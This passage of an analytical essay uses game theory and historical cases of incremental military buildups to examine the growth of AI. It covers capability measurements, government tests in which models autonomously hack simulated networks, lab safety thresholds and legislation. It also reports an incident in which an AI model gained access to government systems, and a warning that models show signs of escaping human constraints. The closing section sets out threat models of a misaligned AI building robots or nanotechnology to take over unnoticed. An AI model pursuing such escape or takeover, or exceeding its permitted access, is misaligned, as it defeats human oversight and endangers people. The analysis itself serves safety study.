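The formal model in *Salami Tactics* uses the same factors. In it, *r* is what the defender would lose by retaliating, and *v* is the chance that retaliating would reverse the step. The influence lost in this step is *i*, and *x* is the further loss the defender expects if it gives way. The defender should accept the step when *r* is greater than *v*(*i* + *x*). A builder can therefore try to change any of the four quantities in its favour, for example by making its gains hard to undo, which lowers *v*.

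The article applies the model to the American annexation of Florida. Between 1810 and 1818 American agents, local rebels and General Andrew Jackson took the territory from Spain piece by piece. Spain saw what was happening, but its empire was breaking up elsewhere and it could not afford a war. The article also applies the model to Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. Putin probably expected sanctions when he annexed Crimea in 2014, and by the end of 2015 his prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion, but Russia kept the peninsula. A builder may accept a penalty if it values the gain enough and nobody is likely to reverse that gain. The cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because they were chosen for their close fit.

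### Why a far-sighted defender may still give way

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) concludes that defenders can lose even when they are far-sighted, whereas the arithmetic so far suggests that they lose because they are short-sighted. In Fearon's model, two states hold shares of a territory. In each round, one proposes a new division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Both sides suffer losses in a war, and the winner takes all the territory. A state with more territory is more likely to win the next war, so each concession weakens the side that makes it.

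Both states know all of this. The defender can see that giving way now will lead to further demands, but it still gives way because, in every round, the rival can make a demand so small that the defender prefers one more round of peace, even at the price of slightly worse odds in the next.

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The rival then takes a slice of *c*(1 − δ)² each round, where *c* is the defender's cost of war, measured so that holding the whole territory for one round is worth 1, and δ is the weight the defender gives to the next round relative to this one. If *c* is 1 and δ is 0.9, the rival takes 1% of the territory each round, and a defender who starts with half of it loses it all in fifty rounds.

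If territory had no effect on military power, the rival would instead take *c*(1 − δ), or 10%, once and then stop. Looking ahead helps the defender by making the slices ten times smaller, but it does not end the slicing. If extra territory improves the odds of winning only a little, the slicing ends at a roughly even division. If it improves the odds a great deal, the side that starts out weaker loses everything or nearly everything.

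Fearon's defender does worse than the one in the ten-step example because its only possible response is an all-out war that it may lose. *Salami Tactics* criticises many earlier models for leaving out milder responses such as sanctions, which real governments do have. But when it came to force, South Korea's position in 1994 was close to that of Fearon's defender, because the feared response to a strike on Yongbyon was a war for the whole peninsula.

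### Sudden jumps

War does break out in Fearon's model when a small concession changes the military odds abruptly. If a river separates two states, each is safe while it holds all of its own bank, but a rival with a foothold there could march on the capital. Even if the rival wants only that strip of land, it cannot convincingly promise to stop there, because nothing would prevent it from demanding more later. The defender may therefore prefer to fight rather than hand the strip over. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive wars and attacks by states that fear being hit first.

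A defender who cares enough about the future will also fight if the prize can only be taken in steps large enough to matter.

Cuba fits this part of the theory well. Kennedy let torpedo boats and anti-aircraft missiles arrive all summer, then came close to war over missiles that could reach Washington. North Korea's unloading of its fuel rods in 1994 was also a jump, because it removed several bombs' worth of plutonium from the reactor at once, and the Pentagon prepared a strike. China's islands grew gradually, and no single added acre was a comparable jump.

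Two cases do not fit this pattern well. In 2003 North Korea extracted the plutonium from those same rods, which was a bigger jump than unloading them, and the United States did not respond. Iran's enrichment grew gradually for years before Israel attacked. The IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the attack, but Israel must have been preparing an operation of that size for much longer. A jump seems to make action more likely without being necessary or sufficient.

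### Who has to move first

Schelling separates deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make someone stop or go back. A driver who parks across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to collide, but a driver who finds the road already blocked has to threaten to ram the other car, which is harder to make believable. Compellence also often requires hurting the other side until it gives way, so the threatener must be able to bear the action for that long. Truman could easily keep refusing to supply the French army, but a bombing campaign is hard to sustain.

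Obama's warning about Scarborough Shoal came before China had built anything there, so it was a deterrent. In the Spratlys, American officials were asking China to stop work it had already started. Since 2006, governments have been asking North Korea to hand over weapons it already has, which is harder still.

Altman argues in an NSI briefing (2018) that a clear declaration of what a government will oppose "is no panacea" and that a tripwire is often the best protection against a fait accompli. A tripwire is a small force placed where an aggressor would have to attack it, like the Western garrison in West Berlin. In a buildup, it would leave the first move to the builder. The briefing also cautions that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation, that an ally's troops may not deter anyone, and that American troops may not be worth the risk. China already held all seven of its Spratly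 reefs, so no other government could have put soldiers on them. The nearest substitute would have been boats in the path of the dredgers, and no government sent any.

A defender who cannot resist every step could resist some of them unpredictably. Schelling suggests that where reliable tripwires are unavailable, "an occasional booby trap placed at random" may do a similar job. If a defender had a one-in-five chance of resisting each of ten steps, a rival would have about an 11% chance of completing all ten undisturbed. Vietnam may have earned a reputation for this kind of unpredictable resistance in 2014, although China has not explained why it has left Vietnam's islands alone.

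### Where to draw a line

A red line can create a jump in what the defender stands to lose, even when the buildup itself has none. In the ten-step example, suppose the defender announces that it will not accept the second step, and that backing down would lose it 25 in credibility. Giving way at that step now means a loss of 10 + 25 = 35, more than the loss of 30 from resisting. Even a defender that looks no further than the current step should therefore resist. If it gives way anyway, it is worse off than if it had not drawn the line.

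Kennedy was in this position in October 1962, when he wished aloud that he had never said he would not allow missiles in Cuba. Schelling gives the Berlin Wall as an example of the opposite outcome. The United States had no clear duty to prevent the wall, but enough people had expected it to act that doing nothing was embarrassing, and its statements about its obligations did not entirely change that. Green and colleagues studied nine incidents in Asian waters and advise leaders to draw only red lines they are willing to uphold. They also think Washington has too often tried to eliminate risk instead of managing it, and that this reassures China that pushing is safe.

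Altman and Miller identify four weaknesses in red lines against nuclear programmes. A line can be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish it from nearby points; imprecise, so that the two sides argue about whether anyone has crossed it; incomplete, so that another route stays open; or impossible to verify. Netanyahu's 2012 line was precise and inspectors could check it, but it was incomplete because Iran could keep installing centrifuges. North Korea's 1994 freeze was also incomplete because it applied to specific plants and did not cover uranium enrichment. The 2012 Leap Day deal was imprecise about whether a satellite launch counted as a missile test. Kennedy's line had fewer of these weaknesses because he named a kind of weapon that analysts could recognise from the air.

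These weaknesses do not prove that a better line would have held. Governments often choose a vague line because they disagree about how much risk to take. On Iran, Obama's line was "no nuclear weapon", whereas Netanyahu's was "no nuclear weapons capability". Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu's position treats having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb as practically the same as having a bomb. An early line like Netanyahu's means threatening war over something ambiguous, while a late one lets the builder get very close to a bomb.

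American officials later avoided choosing a specific limit. *A Redline for Iran?*, by Brewer and Miller, quotes President Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon on his watch, and an envoy's warning about Iranian advances that came "too close for comfort". Iran was already enriching uranium to 60% by then. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects more basically that the search for measurable limits distracted governments from what Iran wanted. That is a fair complaint, but inspectors cannot measure intentions the way they measure uranium.

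### The explanations that survive

Of the explanations in the table, low stakes and the lack of a bearable action fit the cases best, and they fit better together than separately. Governments acted when the loss looked large compared with the harm they expected from preventing it. Washington did not think the Spratlys were worth a naval clash with China. It cared much more about a nuclear North Korea, but the likely result of acting there was a war in Korea and, later, a nuclear war. Israel saw an Iraqi bomb as a mortal danger and expected little retaliation because Iraq was already at war with Iran.

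This explanation can become circular, because anyone can say that a government that did nothing must have thought acting was too risky or harmful. It is informative only when evidence other than the decision itself shows what the risks or harms were. For Korea, that evidence is the Pentagon's casualty estimates. For the Spratlys, it is the Congressional Research Service's 2015 judgement that only military intervention could directly stop the work. For China's restraint towards Vietnam, the only evidence is inference by outsiders, so that row supports the explanation less than the others do.

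North Korea in 2002 is the main exception, because the freeze was a bearable action already in place when the United States stopped the oil deliveries that sustained it. Competing aims and dislike of the bargain explain that decision better, but they are less convincing as a general explanation. Obama presumably wanted China's help with North Korea and the climate as much in March 2016 as in 2015, but he reportedly warned Xi about Scarborough Shoal anyway.

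Building in small steps contributes to inaction mainly by strengthening the two stronger explanations. It makes the loss at any moment look minor, and it gives the builder time to make a response more dangerous. But small steps are neither necessary for inaction nor enough to cause it. North Korea took large steps in early 2003 and nobody stopped it, while Iran's small steps eventually led to bombing.

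In the cases where outsiders interrupted a buildup, the builder also depended on something others could reach, such as ships at sea, a reactor not yet running or a steady supply of oil. China's dredgers were a similar weak point, but only while they were at work.

The stakes also seem to matter in research on larger numbers of cases. Altman's book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to Sanctum Books. In earlier work, Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918, successful or not, were aimed at a "gray area", meaning an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. A grab there was less likely to start a war. According to War on the Rocks, most seizures since 1945 involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration.

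These counts fit the idea that governments tolerate small losses, but they cover seizures of territory. China enlarged reefs that it already held, and North Korea's programme took no territory. The counts also provide little evidence about what happens when a state takes one slice of territory after another. Altman and Miller found only seven sets of cases since 1918 that look like repeated slicing in peacetime, including Germany in the 1930s and the Spratlys.

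### How much twelve cases can show

Twelve cases are very few for testing seven explanations, and they are not independent. Five come from the same sea, three from North Korea and two from Iran. Governments also learned from earlier episodes, as Israel presumably did from its raid on Iraq before it bombed Syria.

If the rows amount to about six separate episodes, a column filled in by tossing a coin would match at least five of the six outcomes about 11% of the time. With seven such columns, at least one would match that well about 56% of the time. So a good fit in one column is weak evidence by itself, especially when the person filling it in already knows how each case ended.

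The table is more useful for ruling out simple claims. One clear exception can show that a condition does not always lead to inaction, or that inaction does not require it. Cuba is the exception for lateness, Iran for small steps, and Vietnam's islands for divided responsibility. The claim that governments weighed the consequences of acting against the stakes also has support outside the table. Kennedy's tapes, the Pentagon's estimates and the South Korean president's plea to Clinton all show officials making this comparison.

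### What publicity did

Publicity rarely changed what a builder did. Photographs of China's dredging in the Spratlys did not stop it, and Iran responded to the IAEA's censure in November 2024 by enriching uranium faster. Publicity had more effect on other governments. ASEAN made its first critical statement about the Spratlys after pictures of the dredging had spread through the press, and the American disclosures before Russia's invasion of Ukraine later helped to unite the allies. China also began to explain itself at length in 2015, after saying little in 2014. These effects could have made a later response easier, but none came in the Spratlys.

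A government that publicizes a buildup also commits itself to responding. A president who shows the public a photograph and calls what it shows unacceptable will lose credibility by doing nothing. That commitment is useful if the president means to act and damaging otherwise. This may be part of why the American protests over the Spratlys did so much harm to Washington's reputation in the region.

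Exposure does little to penalize some builders because they want to be seen. Kim Jong Un publishes pictures of his own enrichment halls. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that since 1945 states have more often taken small territories "to be seen seizing" them than for their resources or inhabitants, and that many of these attempts began with military officers trying to advance their careers.

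Secrecy helped several of the responses. Kennedy saw the U-2 photographs six days before he announced the blockade of Cuba, and he used that time to turn from air strikes to this less dangerous option. His promise to remove American missiles from Turkey also had to stay private. Israel's silence after the raid on Syria let Assad avoid retaliating. The attack might have been riskier if newspapers had reported the Syrian reactor beforehand.

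### Judging restraint with hindsight

Early hesitation looks worse now that we know China finished its islands and North Korea got the bomb. Officials at the time saw many threatening moves that had less serious outcomes. Green and colleagues note that many episodes of Chinese pressure at sea did not achieve China's aims, and repeated salami slicing is rare in Altman's records. A government that fought over every first step would get into many unnecessary conflicts.

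The ten-step example can take account of this. Suppose the defender does not know whether the rival will stop after one slice or take all ten, but will find out at the second step. Resistance always works, but the defender loses 30 by resisting. A defender that waits loses the first slice, worth 10, and then loses another 30 by resisting if the rival continues. If *q* is the probability that the rival continues, the average loss from waiting is 10 + 30*q*, which is less than the 30 lost by resisting at once whenever *q* is below two-thirds. If the loss from resisting rises to 40 by the second step, waiting is better only when *q* is below one-half.

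Even a defender who looks ahead can therefore reasonably let the first step pass, but letting the second or third pass is harder to excuse once the pattern is visible. In the Spratlys, waiting was defensible in April 2014. By January 2015, governments had watched China build an island at Fiery Cross big enough for a runway, and dredgers were starting on two more reefs, so governments had good reason to expect much more new land.

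The criticism of American policy in 2002 rests on estimates that officials had at the time rather than on hindsight. Clinton's decision not to bomb North Korea in 1994, however, still looks right given what he knew then about the likely casualties and the offer of a freeze.

Hindsight also makes action look better than it was. The blockade of Cuba ended well, but Kennedy had thought war quite likely. If war had followed, historians would probably be asking why he could not tolerate missiles in Cuba when the Soviet Union tolerated them in Turkey.

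## The growth of AI as a buildup under observation

The growth of AI is still under way, so nobody can yet judge it with hindsight. Companies in the United States and China are building data centres and training stronger models every few months. They do this mostly for ordinary commercial reasons, and outsiders follow the work closely. Unlike the builders of China's islands and North Korea's bombs, these companies sell the results to the people watching, many of whom want more.

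### What outsiders measure

Data centres are the easiest part of the AI buildup to watch because they are large and need a great deal of electricity. The research group Epoch AI follows the biggest ones in its *Frontier Data Centers* database, which combines satellite photographs with building permits and company statements. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so researchers can estimate how much power the chips will draw by counting the cooling units around a building. As with the runway at Fiery Cross, a photograph does not show what the builder will use the site for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

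Other researchers measure what the models can do. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the length of task, in human time, at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

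The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is estimated more reliably than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours might then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months,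 an error of that size changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). Models did worse when METR gave them tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

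Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI were improving as fast at real work as on the tests, its performance at real work would lag by about 18 months at METR's rate. Naam thinks it is improving much more slowly at real work, so the lag would keep growing.

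Even forecasters who follow these figures closely have trouble predicting them. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

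A third measure comes from the companies themselves. They first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece, and its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model that typically gives the right piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a probability of one in two corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

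In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5. METR calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

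Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems. In some of its tests, a model has to break into a simulated company network and take it over without human help. The first test in the table, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a network that nobody is defending. The second, "Zero Energy", took five months to build, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

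| Model | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | The Last Ones | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | The Last Ones | 22 steps on average; all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

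The institute reported the Mythos result in April 2026 and the Astra results on 1 December (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the harder network to hold "for a lot longer". Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that the model's true success rate on this network is above about 78%, but weaker evidence about real companies, because the network had no active defenders and a configuration mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

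### Inside the companies

All of this is much weaker evidence about models that the companies have not released. METR's November figures are for public models. The AI Security Institute did test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, but only days before, from 10 to 13 November. A company can use a model in its own research for as long as it likes before showing it to anyone.

Companies increasingly use AI to build the next AI. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR look inside the company to see how much this was speeding up its work. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's estimate led them to bring their own forecasts forward. All of them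 now expect that at some point in 2027 AI systems will be able to replace a company's human researchers, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and say where redactions had affected its findings, which is more than most companies allow. But METR was working at Anthropic's invitation, whereas the IAEA's inspectors worked in Iran under a treaty and published the size of the country's uranium stock every few months.

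Anthropic concedes, on the page introducing its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. It proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power between uses. The breakdown of computing power would provide information that satellite photographs cannot. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. For now, it produces the figures itself and could stop publishing them.

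### What companies promised at each threshold

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company or government has said in advance that it will take a specific measure. Anthropic published the first policy based on such thresholds in 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later that year. Companies have since reached several thresholds, so there is a short record of how they responded.

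Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it was applying them to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had this capability, though it had not established that it did. The measures included filters against weapons-related requests and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic acted on partial evidence, which governments in the earlier cases seldom did. Days before, however, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some of its own staff.

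The larger revision came in February 2026, when TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its 2023 policy, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. This is a serious argument, and it applied equally well when the company made the pledge in 2023.

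In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their software. The company restricted a product it could have sold, but no threshold required it to do so. Anthropic wrote in its safety assessment of the model that the decision did not stem from its scaling policy. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

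The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the institute's finding that a competing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had by then reached a similar level of hacking ability. The institute thought such abilities were increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. A company that wants to avoid building a model with dangerous hacking abilities may therefore have to hold back abilities that its customers are paying for.

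OpenAI's strictest promise covered models with its highest rating, "Critical". In its 2023 framework, the company promised to stop developing any model that still rated Critical after safety measures. In the April 2025 version, it promised to halt development at that level only until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The promise had changed from a limit on ability to a requirement for safeguards, and OpenAI would decide whether those were adequate. The 2025 version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection.

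OpenAI defines a model's cybersecurity capability as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. It scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security controls, then released the model. In mid-November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating.

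Whether the models cross the line depends on which part of the definition one uses. The British results support the second part, and the institute said they were consistent with OpenAI's rating. Results on the first part are mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

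The thresholds led companies to add safeguards, tighten security and pay for testing, and they may have kept some attackers from using the models. But no company stopped building stronger models in any of these cases, and the companies rewrote the promises that might have required them to stop. In the terms used for military buildups, they changed how they deployed the new capacity but kept adding to it.

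A company's safeguards on its own service also stop preventing misuse once someone else publishes a similar model. In tests it ran in 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the best models in cybersecurity. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though the institute warned that open models might not match the more recent advances as quickly. So a company's caution seems to give defenders some months to prepare.

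### What governments have done

The main US agreement on AI has no legal force. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a four-point commitment with the White House on audits and internal controls. Duball described it as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the White House set deadlines. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

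AI companies may be subject to one binding rule. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reported that in October, after an Anthropic model gained access to government systems, the White House required AI companies to report security incidents. The administration had not said what would happen to companies that failed to comply.

Congress has produced many AI bills but has not passed any into law. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable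 for a vote on any of these proposals. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders to hold a vote, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

By December there were three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

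- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would leave testing to independent organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

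The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a response in the sense used here, because it could slow the buildup itself. It would also cover the unreleased models that outsiders cannot now see. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would by then have grown 32-fold, from 27 hours to more than 800, or about five months of full-time work. The trend may not last, but if it did, the rules would apply to systems very unlike the ones legislators had debated. The draft partly allows for this by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

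On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law. A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September.

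China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Both governments have publicly expressed concern, but neither has yet announced anything that would slow its own companies.

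These governments understand the buildup better than most governments understood China's dredging in early 2014, and several have said that it could be dangerous, but they lack agreement on what to do. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found American lawmakers under growing pressure to act and divided over how. Competing aims explained only some of the inaction in the earlier cases. They seem to matter more here, because the same governments want the growth, the military uses and the lead over their rivals.

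### Voters and data centres

American voters have been more decisive than their legislators, though about data centres rather than AI models. On 3 November 2026 they sided against the centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire, in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, which would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B.

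Unlike national governments in most of the watched buildups, these voters expected a harm that was near and easy to picture, and that nobody else would deal with for them. They could also act at a local election without much fear of retaliation. A town that refuses a data centre gives up some tax revenue and perhaps a few jobs.

The votes probably slow the buildup only a little. A developer who loses in one county can apply in another, or in another country, and a ban on new buildings does not stop companies from training models in existing ones. The votes could matter more if they spread to whole states with cheap power or influenced candidates. In a poll that Hashim and colleagues describe, voters said they want the next president to support a slowdown in AI. But a restriction that voters adopt because of water bills might disappear once a company agrees to pay for the water, even if the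 models have not changed.

### Agreeing to slow down

Companies say they could slow down more easily together than alone. Suppose two companies would each prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would gain most by racing while the other slowed, and lose most by slowing while the other raced. Each then has a reason to race whatever it expects the other to do. An agreement helps only if each can check that the other is keeping it. This is difficult for AI companies because the details that would prove restraint would often also help a rival catch up. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting METR's report, and Pachocki had to set that concern aside to publish OpenAI's loss.

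American competition law is a further obstacle. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to build less capable AI would do that, even though its purpose would be safety.

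Pachocki's proposal may avoid some of this difficulty. He suggested that each company individually adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the idea to a wider audience. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

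Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve and some objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed with the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. Loss is easy to quantify and useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

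The 1994 North Korean freeze also left another route open, but it was worth having because that route was slower. A limit on loss would be less useful if reinforcement learning proved to be a fast route, as recent gains in programming and mathematics suggest it might. By early December the two companies had exchanged figures and offered to work together but had not agreed on a limit.

### The case for building and steering

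Many people who follow these measurements see no reason to stop, because they think the growth of AI is mostly beneficial and needs steering. The companies naturally agree, and they have a good argument. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The organisations that received Mythos Preview made their software safer with the same ability that had worried Anthropic.

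Supporters of this view can also point out that AI companies are not taking anything from the people who watch them, unlike China when it built inside the Philippines' economic zone. A closer comparison would be Vietnam's islands, which other governments accepted partly because they did not expect Vietnam to misuse them. Stopping would give up benefits people already have to avoid harms that are still uncertain. If only some countries stopped, the others would get the benefits and the power. If Naam is right that real work lags far behind the benchmarks, there is more time to write good rules than the charts suggest.

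The argument for building now and steering later depends on whether steering works, and so far the evidence is mixed. Companies did add safeguards when they reached their thresholds, outside testers have found things the public ought to know, and the bills before Congress are getting more serious. But each company can revise its own thresholds, the White House accord is voluntary, and no national legislature in the cases above has yet passed a law that could slow the growth of AI. Supporters of the argument should want the tools for steering to exist before the models that need them, just as a far-sighted defender in the ten-step example should not wait until the eighth step.

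OpenAI's Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their disagreement with people who want a halt today is partly about when to stop and what evidence would show that control is slipping. Outsiders would have trouble settling it, because much of the relevant evidence is about models that only the companies can test.

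## Would a buildup run by a misaligned AI be stopped?

Outsiders cannot test the models that companies keep to themselves, but they can photograph factories. A misaligned AI that wanted to overpower people, or to manage without them, would need machines, electricity and spare parts, and many people expect the construction to give it away. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists this among the common objections to worrying about an AI takeover: people would see warning signs and "nip it in the bud". The argument goes as follows:

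1. An AI that has no weapons or robots must either seize existing ones or build new ones.
2. Building them takes factories, electricity and time.
3. People would see the construction.
4. So people could stop it.

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that builds ordinary robots and factories "will be visible and attacked before completion". The AI would need to build them because it would otherwise depend on a few data centres that people could bomb, sabotage or unplug. The essay suggests that many stories of AI takeover therefore rely on nanotechnology, microscopic machines that copy themselves and could spread within weeks, before anyone noticed.

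Nobody could hide the factories needed for a large robot buildup from satellites, suppliers or neighbours. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Making 10 million a year would take about twenty times the factory space of Tesla's Texas plant, some 40,000 construction workers, and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the lines. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

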